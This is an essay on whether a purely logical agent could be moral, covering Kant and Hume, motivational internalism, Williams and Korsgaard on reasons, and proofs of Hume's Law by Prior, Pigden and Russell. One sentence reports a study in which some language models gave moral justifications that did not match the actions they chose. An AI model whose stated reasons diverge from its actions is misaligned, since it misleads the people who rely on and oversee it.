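# Could a purely logical agent have morality, and would it learn to move away from pure logic?

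## What is a purely logical agent, and what would count as its having morality?

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether morality rests on reason or on feeling. Moral rationalists, the best known of whom is Immanuel Kant, hold that reason alone can show an agent what is right, so anyone who rejects morality makes a mistake in reasoning. Moral sentimentalists, the best known of whom is David Hume, hold that moral judgement depends on sentiments, meaning felt attitudes for or against something, such as sympathy, guilt or indignation. On this view, reason without sentiments yields no morality. Kant and Hume wrote in the eighteenth century, and philosophers still defend both positions.

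If rationalism is right, an agent that reasons perfectly but feels nothing has all it needs to tell right from wrong, whereas sentimentalism implies that it lacks something reasoning can't replace. But people use "purely logical" for at least three different kinds of agent, and they also mean different things by "having morality", so two people can give opposite answers without really disagreeing.

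### Three agents on a riverbank

Suppose a stranger is drowning close to the bank of a shallow river. An agent on the bank could wade in and pull the stranger out, but its clothes would get wet.

The first kind of agent, which we will call the deducer, only draws conclusions. It holds some premises, infers whatever follows validly from them (whatever cannot be false if the premises are true), and never contradicts itself. From what it sees, it can conclude that the stranger will die unless someone goes in, and that it could go in itself. Those facts alone do not imply that it ought to go in. That conclusion does follow if the deducer also holds the premise that one ought to prevent a death when doing so requires little sacrifice. But if it instead holds the premise that one ought never to interfere with strangers, it follows just as validly that it ought not to go in. As long as each premise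 is consistent with its other beliefs, the deducer has no grounds for preferring one to the other.

Even with the helpful premise, a deducer may not act, because it has beliefs, possibly including beliefs about what it ought to do, but no intentions. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, distinguish theoretical reasoning, which ends in new beliefs, from practical reasoning, which ends in new intentions. An agent should revise a belief that doesn't match the world, but it acts on an intention by changing the world to match it.

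When people call someone coldly logical, they usually have in mind another kind of agent, the planner, which wants something and goes about getting it without fuss. The planner has final goals, which are things it wants for their own sake. It also has instrumental rationality, which means it chooses effective means to its goals without judging the goals.

Whether the planner wades in depends on what it wants. In decision theory, the planner multiplies the value it places on each possible outcome of an action by the probability of that outcome, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total (its "expected utility"). Suppose the planner assigns a value of −1 to getting its clothes wet and *w* to the stranger's survival, and wading in has a 90% chance of saving the stranger, who otherwise dies. Wading in scores 0.9*w* − 1 and staying put scores 0, so the planner goes in if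 *w* is above roughly 1.1. A planner with *w* = 0 walks on, and its arithmetic is just as good as that of a planner with *w* = 100, which wades in. The theory does constrain preferences (an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C), but both planners can satisfy the constraints.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) explains why moral philosophers worry about the view that instrumental rationality is the whole of practical rationality. If that view is right, an agent is not irrational in refusing to act morally when morality does not serve its ends. The entry's example is a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows that pressing a certain button will do it. His intention to press the button fits with everything else he wants. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean roughly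 skill at planning. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on an island.

The planner already has more than logic. It has goals, which it did not get by inference, and it follows a norm of taking the means to them. Wallace and Kiesewetter point out that this norm is itself an objective requirement, so accepting it is inconsistent with rejecting all objective requirements on principle. Many philosophers also think the norm leaves a choice open. An agent is incoherent if it intends to save the stranger, knows that this requires wading in, and does not intend to wade in. On this view, it can restore coherence either by wading in or by giving up on the rescue.

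The remaining, reflective agent reasons about which goals to have. It can do some of this using only its existing goals as a standard. It may find that a desire rests on a false belief, such as wanting to drink from a bottle it thinks holds gin when it holds petrol. Or it may find that a goal is too vague to act on. An agent that wants to be a good neighbour, but has never asked who counts as a neighbour, might work out on the riverbank that the stranger does. An agent without a goal of that sort could not reach this conclusion by clarifying its goals.

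A more ambitious kind of reflection would find fault with the agent's ends themselves. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference was irrational even if the man's planning was flawless. Bostrom takes no stand on that, since his thesis concerns only intelligence. If Parfit was right, a reflective agent might also discover that caring more about dry clothes than about a life is a mistake, whatever it wanted before.

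An agent might make that discovery by thinking about prudence. Many people think it is rational to give weight to desires they don't have yet but will have next year. Wallace and Kiesewetter ask, also following Parfit, why other people's desires shouldn't count if desires at other times do. This is a good question, but it doesn't prove that other people's desires count, because a selfish agent can reply that next year's desires will be its own, unlike a stranger's.

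Strictly speaking, only the deducer is a purely logical agent, because it follows nothing but valid inference and consistency. When people are confident that such an agent could be moral, or that it would be a monster, it is often because they are implicitly picturing one of the other two.

### Behaving, judging and being moved

An automatic buoy that inflates when it detects a body in the water could save the drowning stranger, and so could a passer-by who jumps in for the reward money. If having morality means behaving rightly, both have it, at least on this occasion. The Earl of Shaftesbury, who introduced the idea of a moral sense in the early eighteenth century, thought this standard far too low. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014), he held that even the kindest dog cannot be virtuous, because it cannot reflect on its own kindness and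 act on the approval that such reflection brings.

A stricter standard is judging rightly, which depends on how the agent reaches its verdict. Joshua May, a philosopher who wrote a paper in *Nature* with researchers from Google DeepMind, explained to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news outlet, how moral competence differs from moral performance. Performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, and competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. One can test for competence by changing the details of a case. It matters morally whether a lie to one's spouse protects a surprise party, but not whether it happens on a Monday. On the riverbank, the verdict should change if the "drowning" stranger turns out to be a diver at practice, but not if the stranger is wearing a green coat.

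Researchers disagree about how to score such judgement. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), frontier language models wrote marking schemes for moral cases that captured 83–89% of the considerations in human-written ones, which is fairly good evidence that the models can identify what matters. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) objects to measuring competence against a human answer key, since people's values differ, and proposes looking at the structure of an agent's judgements instead. That proposal has some appeal for an agent that is nothing like a human, but the planner with *w* = 0 shows that an agent's judgements can be well structured even if it is indifferent to a death.

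Predicting moral judgements can be mistaken for making them. The deducer can learn that people condemn anyone who walks past a drowning stranger, and can predict their verdicts very accurately. But "people condemn this" is a fact about people, and the deducer can believe it without thinking that walking past is wrong.

The most demanding standard requires an agent to be moved to act by its moral judgement. Someone can think they should go back to work but read a mystery novel for another hour, which philosophers call akrasia, or weakness of will. Similarly, the bystander can rightly and sincerely conclude "I ought to go in" but stay on the bank. Research on language models now makes similar distinctions. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) lists moral judgement, moral motivation (standing by one's stated principles) and moral implementation (carrying the decision out under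 pressure) as separate skills. In a test of 13 models, *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that some gave moral justifications that did not match the actions they chose.

Motivational internalism is the claim that anyone who sincerely judges an act right is thereby at least somewhat moved to do it. This allows for the weak-willed bystander, who presumably felt some pull towards the water, but rules out an agent that makes sincere moral judgements and is never moved by them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Sentimentalism* lists internalism as a premise of Hume's best-known argument against rationalism. If internalism is false, a deducer that is never moved to act could still be a perfectly good moral judge.

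Responsibility is a separate question, because an agent might behave, judge and even be moved as a good person would, and it might still be unfair to blame it when it fails. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some autonomy, and they deliberately leave open whether such a system has human-like motives or bears any moral responsibility.

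### An argument that nobody could refuse

In *Self-interest*, a Stanford lecture, Moore and Gottlieb test rationalism against sentimentalism by asking whether there is a moral argument that every rational being must accept. If rationalism is true, there is one, but if sentimentalism is true, there is none unless we also assume that the being has certain sentiments. They invite students to look for such an argument and suggest starting with the least controversial moral conclusion available.

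The drowning case can be written as an argument with three premises: the stranger will die without help, you can easily help, and one ought to prevent a death when one easily can. It follows that you ought to help. Every rational being must grant that inference, but may not have to grant the third premise. A rationalist has to show that denying it involves an error of reasoning. Kant, in brief, answered that the immoral agent's own will is inconsistent. A sentimentalist expects no such error to be found, and thinks the premise looks irresistible only because nearly everyone who hears it already cares whether strangers live.

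Much also depends on what "rational being" means. If it means the deducer, the rationalist has to derive morality from consistency among beliefs, which is very hard. If it means an agent able to recognise which ends are worth having, the rationalist's job is far easier, but a sentimentalist will suspect that this definition of "rational" already includes morality. I think most of the difficulty comes from this ambiguity, because each side can pick the sense that suits it.

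The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the sceptical side its modern form. As Moore and Gottlieb present him, an agent has a reason to do something only if some motive it already has counts in favour of doing it. He called the collection of an agent's motives its "subjective motivational set". Deliberation can add motives to the set or remove them, but it has to start from something already there. A rational being whose set contains nothing that favours the rescue may therefore be outside morality altogether. We could fear or restrain such a being, but we could not argue it into admitting that it should have gone in. Moore and Gottlieb likewise ask whether moral argument would persuade intelligent aliens.

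Sentimentalists disagree about what an unfeeling agent would miss. Kauppinen (2012) says in *Sentimentalism* that they share the view that human reactions such as outrage and admiration are fundamental to ethics, which needs no moral law that binds all rational creatures. Some sentimentalists say that a moral judgement is such a reaction, so an agent without reactions makes no moral judgements. Others say that moral facts are facts about what people resent or admire. If so, an unfeeling agent might learn right from wrong by studying people who have these reactions, much as a colour-blind person learns which fruits are red from people who can see the difference.

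The word "sentiment" is also ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on sentimentalism uses it broadly, to cover desires and plans, and Hume's "passions" also include desires. If a planner feels nothing but its final goal is that strangers should live, it has a sentiment in this broad sense but not in the narrow sense, where a sentiment is something felt.

### Rejecting logic and adding to it

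None of this requires a moral agent to stop reasoning. Hume wrote that before we can judge by sentiment, "it is often necessary, we find, that much reasoning should precede". An agent rejects logic if it believes both that the rope will reach the stranger and that it won't. But if it cares about the stranger and infers from the length of the rope that it should wade in, it has added a concern to its logic without breaking any logical rule.

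An agent can also have practical reasons, not especially moral ones, to tolerate a little real illogic. Bostrom discusses the "Dutch book", a set of bets that each look favourable to an agent with inconsistent probabilities but together guarantee it a loss. An agent that never bets, or never meets a clever bookmaker, loses little by leaving the inconsistency alone, and saves some effort.

An agent might come to act on more than logic by revising its goals after reflection. A planner normally has good reason not to do this, because a goal is less likely to be achieved once the agent stops wanting it. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as an agent with a final goal about its own goals, which might want to become an agent moved by compassion. People do something similar when they decide to have a child whom they do not yet care about but expect to value for the child's own sake.

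Another way starts with a planner that will break any promise as soon as doing so benefits it. Such a planner may find that nobody makes deals with it. It could then do better by its own standards if it made keeping its commitments a final goal and let others verify the change. David Gauthier defended moral constraints on broadly these lines, as a policy justified by enlightened self-interest. The agent adopts the disposition because deciding case by case has served it badly, not because it has become convinced that honesty is good.

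An agent that acquires human-like dispositions from data makes no such decision. In 2012, Bostrom suggested that a digital copy of a human brain might inherit the original's motives. Language models are another case, since they learn by predicting mostly human-written text. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* proposes that they pick up the conventions of mature moral talk in alignment training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour, though the paper calls this a correlational inference and not a proven cause. Such a system was never purely logical, so it does not really move away from pure logic.

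The deducer is the hardest of the agents to change. It has no goals to reconsider and no losses to avoid, so only new premises change its conclusions.

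## Why did Hume think that reason alone cannot produce morality?

Hume's main opponents thought that people discover right and wrong much as they discover mathematical truths. Samuel Clarke, an early eighteenth-century English clergyman and philosopher, held that preserving an innocent person's life is fitting in itself, and that taking it without justification is unfitting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* explains that Clarke considered denying this as irrational as denying that three times three is nine. If he was right, an agent that reasoned perfectly and felt nothing could work out its duties as easily as it does arithmetic.

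### The argument from influence

Hume's best-known reply is in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Moral judgements can influence what people do.
2. Reason alone cannot influence what anyone does.
3. So moral judgements do not come from reason alone.

Hume supports the first premise by pointing out that nobody would teach moral rules if they had no effect, and that people avoid some actions because they think them unjust. He claims only that moral judgement gives people some motive to act, not that it always outweighs their other motives.

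Hume had already defended the second premise in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, an earlier section of the *Treatise*. He thought there were only two kinds of reasoning. We use the first, demonstration, to work out how ideas are related, as in arithmetic. A merchant may add up what he owes someone, but the total leads him to pay only because he wants to settle the debt. We use the second, probable reasoning, to learn from experience what causes what. Finding out that a fruit is good for you won't make you eat it if you don't care about your health. In both cases the impulse to act comes from a desire, and reasoning only directs it.

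Hume infers that reason cannot resist a desire either, since only a contrary impulse can stop an impulse, and reason produces none. In this context, he writes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

People seem to experience reason overcoming desire, for example when they refuse a second slice of cake. Hume argues that some passions, such as concern for one's future health, benevolence and kindness to children, are so calm that we mistake them for reason. He thinks that what we call strength of mind is calm passions prevailing over violent ones. This may well be true, but it makes his view hard to test by introspection. Whenever someone reports acting on reason alone, Hume can say that a calm passion was at work, and a rationalist can reply that the supposed calm passion is really reason.

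There is also a gap between Hume's premises and his conclusion. An argument of the same form has true premises and a false conclusion: forecasts of rain make people carry umbrellas, a computer alone can't make anyone carry an umbrella, so a computer alone can't produce a forecast of rain. This fails because a forecast affects people only with the help of their wish to stay dry. Hume's argument avoids the problem only if moral judgements influence us without the help of any further desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* notes that this stronger claim is controversial and that Hume offers no support for it.

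The entry also describes a tension with Hume's theory of causation, which holds that we can learn what causes what only from experience. If that is right, he can't rule out in advance that a belief might produce a motive, and elsewhere in the *Treatise* he seems to say that beliefs about future pleasure and pain do. Some interpreters defend him by taking "reason" to mean the activity of comparing ideas. On that reading, he shows only that comparing ideas is a different activity from telling right from wrong.

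### The amoralist

Suppose a man on the riverbank says, "I know I ought to save that person, and I have no inclination whatever to do it." Philosophers call him an amoralist. Unlike a weak-willed person, he feels no desire to help. If he means what he says, then motivational internalism is false, because a moral judgement can leave the person who makes it completely unmoved. The opposing view, externalism, allows for this.

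Internalists usually deny that the amoralist means his moral claims. The British philosopher R. M. Hare suggested that amoralists use moral words in inverted commas, so that "I ought to" means something like "other people would say that I ought to". On this view, the amoralist is in the same position as a deducer that has learned to predict human verdicts.

Externalists such as David Brink find this unconvincing. An amoralist might argue intelligently about hard cases, change his verdict when he learns that the "drowning" stranger is a diver at practice, and still ask why he should care. The case is even harder to dismiss when the person used to care. A charity worker who becomes severely depressed may still think she ought to help people, and give the same reasons as last year, but no longer feel motivated to help. It would be odd to say that she has forgotten what "ought" means.

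The Australian philosopher Michael Smith defends a weaker internalism, in which anyone who judges an act right has some motive to do it unless they are being irrational. That fits the depressed charity worker, whose illness interferes with her practical reasoning. It also implies that a healthy, clear-headed amoralist is irrational. Hume could not accept this, because he denied that lacking a desire is ever contrary to reason.

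Smith's main evidence is that decent people's motives normally change when their moral judgments do. If you persuade a decent person that the party they were going to vote for is morally worse than its rival, they normally become inclined to vote for the rival. Externalists can explain this by saying that decent people have a standing desire to do whatever is right. Smith replied that this makes good people sound strange, because good people care about their friends or about a drowning stranger, not just about doing whatever is right. But good people could easily have both concerns, and someone who doesn't know what they ought to do often wants to do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be.

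The observation that morality influences people can't settle the dispute, because externalists accept it too. If externalism is true, Hume's first premise is true only in the sense that forecasts make people carry umbrellas, which they do only when people also want to stay dry. His conclusion then doesn't follow, and a deducer might know that it ought to go in but have no tendency to do so.

### Could a belief move an agent by itself?

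Other critics reject Hume's second premise. In 1970, the American philosopher Thomas Nagel granted that people who act on purpose always want, in some sense, to do what they are doing, but he denied that the want always comes first. Someone who will be living in Rome next year may want to learn Italian now because they see that they will need it, even if they have no craving for the language. Nagel called such desires "motivated", in contrast to desires like hunger, which simply come over us. He thought concern for other people could arise in a similar way, from recognising that they are as real as oneself.

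The philosopher John McDowell argued that a kind person sees a situation differently from an unkind one. On the riverbank, both notice the stranger and the cold water, but the kind person sees the stranger's danger as a conclusive reason to help. McDowell held that this way of seeing the situation can be right or wrong, as a belief can, and that it explains the rescue without a separate desire. A Humean will object that someone else could see everything the kind person sees and walk on. McDowell answers that this other person does not see the situation in the same way. He may be right, but his claim is hard to check, since the main evidence that two people see the situation differently is that they act differently.

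Hume had another argument for his second premise, which philosophers call the representation argument, and it does not depend on observing what moves people. A belief can be true or false because it represents something, accurately or not. Passions, choices and actions do not represent anything. Hume writes that his anger no more refers to another object than does his being thirsty, or sick, or more than five feet tall. Since reason is the discovery of truth and falsehood, and passions, choices and actions cannot be true or false, they can neither agree with reason nor contradict it.

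Hume allows that we loosely call a passion unreasonable when a person fears something that does not exist, or chooses means that won't achieve their end. Even then, strictly speaking, the mistake is in the person's judgement rather than the passion. Apart from those two cases, he says, a man who would rather have the whole world destroyed than his finger scratched is not going against reason. Hume does not recommend this preference or deny that we can condemn it, but he thinks the condemnation does not come from reason.

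Hume denies that immorality consists in the mistaken judgements themselves. Someone who wrongly thinks a fruit will taste good, and then tries to pick it the wrong way, has made both of the possible mistakes but done nothing wicked. Hume also rejects the English philosopher William Wollaston's theory that bad actions are bad because they declare something false. He imagines a passer-by who sees him through a window with his neighbour's wife and concludes that she is Hume's own wife. On Wollaston's theory, Hume says, he would have been innocent if he had closed the shutters, because nobody would have been misled.

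The representation argument is weaker than it looks when applied to emotions. Anger is normally directed at someone for something they did, and it seems misplaced if they did not do it. Hume can say that the only mistake is the false belief, but his comparison of anger with being five feet tall is clearly wrong, because height is not about anything.

Another problem is that an agent can seem irrational without having any false beliefs. For example, it might intend the rescue but not the wading that it knows to be necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that interpreters disagree about what Hume would say about this case. Some think he accepted that reason requires us to take the means to our ends. Others think he denied that reason makes any demands on action, in which case even the planner's efficiency is not a form of rationality.

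Smith's defence of Hume keeps the contrast between beliefs and desires but drops the claim that passions are about nothing. It relies on the idea of direction of fit, which an example from Elizabeth Anscombe helps to explain. A man goes round a shop with a shopping list, and a detective follows him, writing down everything he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match what is in the basket, the detective should correct the list, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, the shopper should change what is in the basket. Beliefs are like the detective's list, and desires are like the shopper's.

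Smith distinguishes beliefs from desires by what each tends to do. If you believe the stranger is safe and then see them go under, the belief tends to disappear, but a desire for them to be safe tends to persist and make you do something about it. To act for a reason is to have a goal, and to have a goal is to be in a state that tends to make the world fit it. That state is a desire. So an agent won't act on its beliefs, however true they are, without a desire as well. This is usually called the Humean theory of motivation.

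A follower of McDowell can say that the kind person is in a single state with both directions of fit, which matches the world in one respect and changes it in another. Smith answers that if this were a single state, a person could not lose one half and keep the other, but the depressed charity worker has lost the motive and still has the belief. This is a good reply, though McDowell would probably say that her illness has also distorted how she sees things.

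However, Smith's argument shows only that a desire must be present when an agent acts, not where the desire came from. Nagel could agree that the future resident of Rome now wants to learn Italian, but add that reasoning produced this desire. Smith himself thinks that a rational agent will start to want something once it believes it would want it if it were fully rational. He accepts the Humean theory of motivation but is still a moral rationalist. To rule out that combination, Hume needs to show that reasoning cannot produce a new desire without starting from an existing one.

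### Williams and Korsgaard

Bernard Williams tried to show something close to this. *Internal and external reasons* begins with a simple model on which an agent has a reason to do something only if it would serve one of the agent's desires. Williams calls this model "sub-Humean" because Hume's own views were more complicated, and he sets out to improve it.

In the improved version, an agent has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from existing motives could lead the agent to do it. A desire that rests on a false belief, such as the wish to drink petrol mistaken for gin, does not give the agent a reason. The motives can include loyalties, projects and patterns of emotional reaction as well as desires, and deliberation can involve imagination. A bystander who has never thought about what drowning is like might care a great deal once he pictured it vividly, and if so, he already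 has a reason to go into the water.

Reasons that meet this condition are "internal", and a reason that applied to an agent regardless of its motives would be "external". Williams argued that there are no external reasons, because an agent must be able to act on any reason it has, and the reason must then be able to explain the action. Suppose somebody tells the planner that it has a reason to save strangers, although none of its motives favours saving them. That reason could explain a rescue only if the planner came to accept it by deliberating correctly and gained a new motive as a result. On Williams's view, the planner has no motive from which to start that deliberation. A moving speech or a head injury might change what it wants, but neither would show that it had been overlooking a reason.

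Williams's best-known example is Owen Wingrave, a character in a story by Henry James. Owen's family insist that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but he hates everything about military life. If nothing in his motives favours enlisting, then on Williams's view his family's claim is false. Williams says that we can still call a man who mistreats his wife cruel or selfish, but that we may be wrong to add that he has a reason to stop.

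The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998) contrasts this with Kant, for whom knowing that an action is right gives an agent a reason to do it, whatever the agent desires. Philosophers still disagree about how Williams's argument works. *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* contends that most readers have misunderstood it, and *Internalism From the Ethnographic Stance* (2025) connects it to his liberalism in politics.

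In 1986, the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued that reasoning like Williams's assumes what it needs to prove. She agreed that a reason must be able to move a rational agent. But grief, rage or exhaustion can stop anyone from responding to a reason they have. A patient who badly wants to live, and knows that only an operation can save him, may be too frightened to go to hospital, but he still has a reason to go. So we can require only that reasons move agents insofar as those agents are rational.

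What would move a fully rational agent depends on the principles of reason. If they only require agents to take the means to their ends, the planner cannot reason its way to the rescue. But if reason also includes a principle requiring every rational agent to give weight to a stranger's life, a rational planner would respond to it, and the planner's ability to respond would already be among its motives. Williams's condition would be met, and morality would still bind everyone. So his condition leads to scepticism about morality only for someone who already doubts that reason includes such a principle.

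Korsgaard's reply is convincing as a criticism, but it doesn't establish that such a principle exists. Rationalists still have to produce one and show that rejecting it is a mistake in reasoning. Even if they succeed, their principle won't lead the deducer to act, because the deducer forms only beliefs, not intentions.

### The sapling and the parricide

Hume also argued that reason alone could not discover right and wrong, whether or not the discovery would move anyone. He said we reason either by comparing ideas or by inferring matters of fact. If reason alone could discover vice, vice would have to be either a relation we can demonstrate or a fact we can infer.

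He tests the first possibility with the example of an oak whose acorn grows into a sapling that eventually overshadows and kills the parent tree. Hume asks what relation is present when a child murders a parent but missing when the sapling kills the oak. In both cases, a parent produces offspring that later destroys it. If wickedness consisted in these relations, the sapling would be as guilty as the murderer.

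An obvious objection is that the child chose to kill and the sapling did not. Hume answers that the choice is only the cause of the killing, just as the laws of matter cause the oak's death, and that different causes can produce the same relations. But Hume overlooks that choosing to kill someone involves knowing who they are and intending their death, which are relations to the victim that no tree can have. Moreover, Clarke was talking about relations between rational beings, and a sapling is not one.

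Hume gave a better argument in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He compares Oedipus, who killed his father without knowing who he was, with the emperor Nero, who knowingly had his mother Agrippina killed. Since Nero wasn't missing any facts, we detest what he did because we feel something he had become hardened to, not because we notice a relation he overlooked. Hume makes a similar point about ingratitude in the same appendix. Repaying goodwill with ill will and repaying ill will with goodwill both involve a contrast between the two attitudes, but we condemn the first and often admire the second.

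As for matters of fact, Hume asks the reader to examine a deliberate murder from every side. We find motives, intentions and thoughts, but no further fact that is the vice. We find the vice only when we look inside ourselves and notice a feeling of disapproval. He closes the section by complaining that moralists move from "is" to "ought" without explaining how one follows from the other.

A rationalist can say that Nero did overlook a fact, which is that he had a decisive reason not to kill his mother. Hume would reasonably ask where this fact is and how reason detects it, but he assumes that every fact is either a relation like those in geometry or something we learn about through cause and effect. Rationalists reject that list, so they need to explain what it leaves out.

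### Approval, sympathy and the general point of view

Hume concluded that since we do not learn what is virtuous through reason, we must learn it through feeling. He writes in *Moral distinctions deriv'd from a moral sense* that morality is "more properly felt than judg'd of". In his view, to approve or disapprove of someone's character is to feel a particular kind of pleasure or discomfort when we contemplate it.

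Hume thought that moral approval is a distinct kind of pleasure, which we get from a character when we consider it in general, without regard to our own interests. That is why we can admire an enemy's courage even though it harms us. A good wine gives us a different kind of pleasure, so we don't call it virtuous, just as we don't call it harmonious even though we enjoy both wine and music.

This disinterested pleasure comes from what Hume calls sympathy, a process that passes feelings from one person to another. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, he compares people to strings tuned alike, so that when one vibrates the others do too. We infer someone's feeling from its outward signs and form an idea of it so lively that it turns into the feeling itself. We can also infer a feeling from its causes. Hume says that watching assistants heat the irons and lay out the bandages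 before an operation would be enough to fill him with pity and terror. A generous person tends to make others happy, and we share that happiness, so we enjoy contemplating generosity.

Hume notices a serious objection to this account. We sympathise more with friends than with strangers, but we don't think that a virtue is worth less in China than in England. He replies that we correct for distance. A hard-working servant may inspire more affection in us than Marcus Brutus, the Roman who helped to kill Caesar, but we don't rank the servant's character higher, because we know we would feel more affection for Brutus if we were equally close to him. To make a moral judgement, we set aside our own position and sympathise with the people who deal with the person we are judging. Hume says that without such a shared standpoint, we could hardly talk to one another about character.

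This correction takes a lot of thought, as does working out which traits benefit people. *Hume's Ethics* (2023) therefore stresses that Hume gave reason a major role in determining moral principles. In *Of the General Principles of Morals*, the opening section of the *Enquiry*, he suspected that reason and sentiment work together in nearly all moral judgements. But he still thought the final verdict probably depends on a feeling that nature has given the whole species. He believed only disease or madness could remove this feeling, which makes psychopathy an interesting test of his theory.

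### A being with reason and no feeling

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that, for Hume, purely rational beings without feelings could not understand the difference between virtue and vice. That seems right if moral ideas are copies of moral feelings, which is one interpretation of Hume's view. A purely logical agent would then lack the idea of vice, much as a person blind from birth lacks the idea of red, although it might learn to use the word "vice".

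But interpreters disagree about whether Hume thought a moral judgement was a feeling, or a belief about what human spectators would feel from the general point of view. If it is a belief, the deducer could form it by studying people, perhaps more reliably than we do, because it has no partiality towards friends to overcome.

On any of these readings, Hume expects such knowledge not to affect what the deducer does. He writes in the *Enquiry* that once people have no warmth towards virtue and no disgust at vice, morality "is no longer a practical study".

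A planner that wants strangers to live is different, because it has a motive and will wade in. But if it has no other sentiments, it does not feel approval or disapproval. It wants the stranger out of the water but feels nothing about the character of the man who walked past.

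## Can logic take an agent from facts to duties?

Hume ended his case against the rationalists by complaining about how moralists argue. They begin with claims about what is or is not so, such as proofs that God exists or descriptions of human affairs. Then, without announcing the change, they make claims about what people ought or ought not to do. Hume writes that "ought" expresses a new relation, and that it seems "altogether inconceivable" that anyone could deduce it from entirely different relations.

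Hume's Law is the modern name for the claim that no "ought" follows from an "is". If it is true, a purely logical agent that starts with only facts could know everything about the river, the stranger and its own strength, and still be unable to infer that it ought to go in.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, interpreters disagree about what Hume meant. Some think he was denying that moral judgements state facts. Others think he meant only that people first discover virtue and vice through feeling, and can then reason from facts about someone's character to a moral conclusion.

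On the simplest reading, Hume was making a point about valid inference. In *Hume on Is and Ought*, the philosopher Charles Pigden connects this point with what Hume learned as a student at Edinburgh, where his logic professor taught that a valid conclusion contains nothing new and only rearranges the terms of the premises. From "all sailors can swim" and "Ana is a sailor" we can infer "Ana can swim", because Ana and swimming are both already in the premises. On this view, a conclusion can't contain "ought" unless the premises do.

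On this reading, Hume was ruling out a fallback for rationalists, who might admit that no moral truth is self-evident but still hope to deduce morality from self-evident non-moral truths. They can't do this if a deduction can't introduce anything new.

### Tea-drinking and New Zealanders

The New Zealand logician Arthur Prior defended Hume's Law early in his career, but in 1960 he changed his mind and published this inference:

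- Premise: Tea-drinking is common in England.
- Conclusion: Either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

The inference is valid, because "either A or B" is true whenever A is true. If the conclusion counts as a moral claim, Prior has derived a moral claim from a fact. If it doesn't, he can use it as a non-moral premise in a second inference:

- Premise: Tea-drinking is not common in England.
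- Premise: Either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
- Conclusion: All New Zealanders ought to be shot.

This is also valid, and its conclusion is certainly moral. So however we classify the "either/or" sentence, one of the two inferences goes from non-moral premises to a moral conclusion.

Prior's trick would not give the deducer any duties. If it knows that tea-drinking is common in England, it can infer the "either/or" sentence. But to infer from that sentence a duty to shoot anyone, it would have to believe that tea-drinking is not common, and then it would no longer have grounds for the "either/or" sentence. Even so, the example refutes Hume's Law as people usually state it, so the law's defenders needed a more careful version.

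Pigden, in *On the Triviality of Hume's Law*, observes that Prior's premise also entails that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs. Pigden says an expression occurs "vacuously" in a conclusion if we can replace it with any other expression of the same grammatical type and the inference stays valid. "Ought to be shot" is vacuous in Prior's first conclusion, and so is "are hedgehogs" in Pigden's version. Pigden proved that if a predicate appears in the conclusion of a valid inference but not in the premises, it is vacuous.

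This rules out inferring "you ought to wade in" from facts about the river, because if that inference were valid, the same facts would also entail "you are a hedgehog". It allows Prior's first inference, where the moral words in the conclusion could be replaced without making the inference invalid, and his second, where a premise already contains the moral words.

Pigden's proof applies only if "ought" is an ordinary word like "hedgehog", and not a logical word like "not" or "all", whose meaning stays fixed when we test an inference. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz treated "ought" as a logical word and proved a different result. If "ought" appears in the conclusion but not in the premises, we can replace the predicates that come after it without making the inference invalid. In Pigden's example, if a conclusion that includes the claim that we ought to smite the godless followed from facts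 alone, a parallel conclusion about smiting the godly would follow too. So facts alone cannot yield an "ought" that favours one action over another, provided the logic has no built-in principle linking "ought" to what is the case.

### Changing the standards

Schurz's proviso leaves out the principle that "ought" implies "can", which many philosophers accept. George Mavrodes used this principle against Hume's Law in 1964. If "ought" implies "can", then from the fact that you cannot reach the stranger, it follows that you have no duty to reach the stranger. That looks like a moral conclusion from a non-moral premise.

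Gillian Russell, in *How to Prove Hume's Law* (2022), offers a version that covers both Mavrodes and Prior. She uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be, and supposes that some of them are ideal (she calls them "superb"). "You ought to wade in" is true if, in every ideal world, you wade in. Changing the moral standards then means changing which worlds count as ideal and leaving everything else as it was.

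Russell calls a sentence normative if some change of standards could turn it from true to false. "You ought to wade in" is normative, but "the water is cold" is not, because it stays true whatever the standards are. She proves that a normative conclusion never follows from non-normative premises, unless the conclusion stays true under every change of standards whenever the premises are true.

Suppose the premises are true, and some change of standards would make the conclusion false. The premises are non-normative, so they stay true when the standards change. With true premises and a false conclusion, the inference is invalid.

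Prior's first inference falls under the "unless" clause, because when tea-drinking is common in England, "either tea-drinking is common or all New Zealanders ought to be shot" is true whatever the standards are. The theorem does not apply to his second inference, because its premises taken together are normative. Mavrodes's inference also falls under the "unless" clause, because if you don't reach the stranger in any possible world, you don't reach them in any ideal world.

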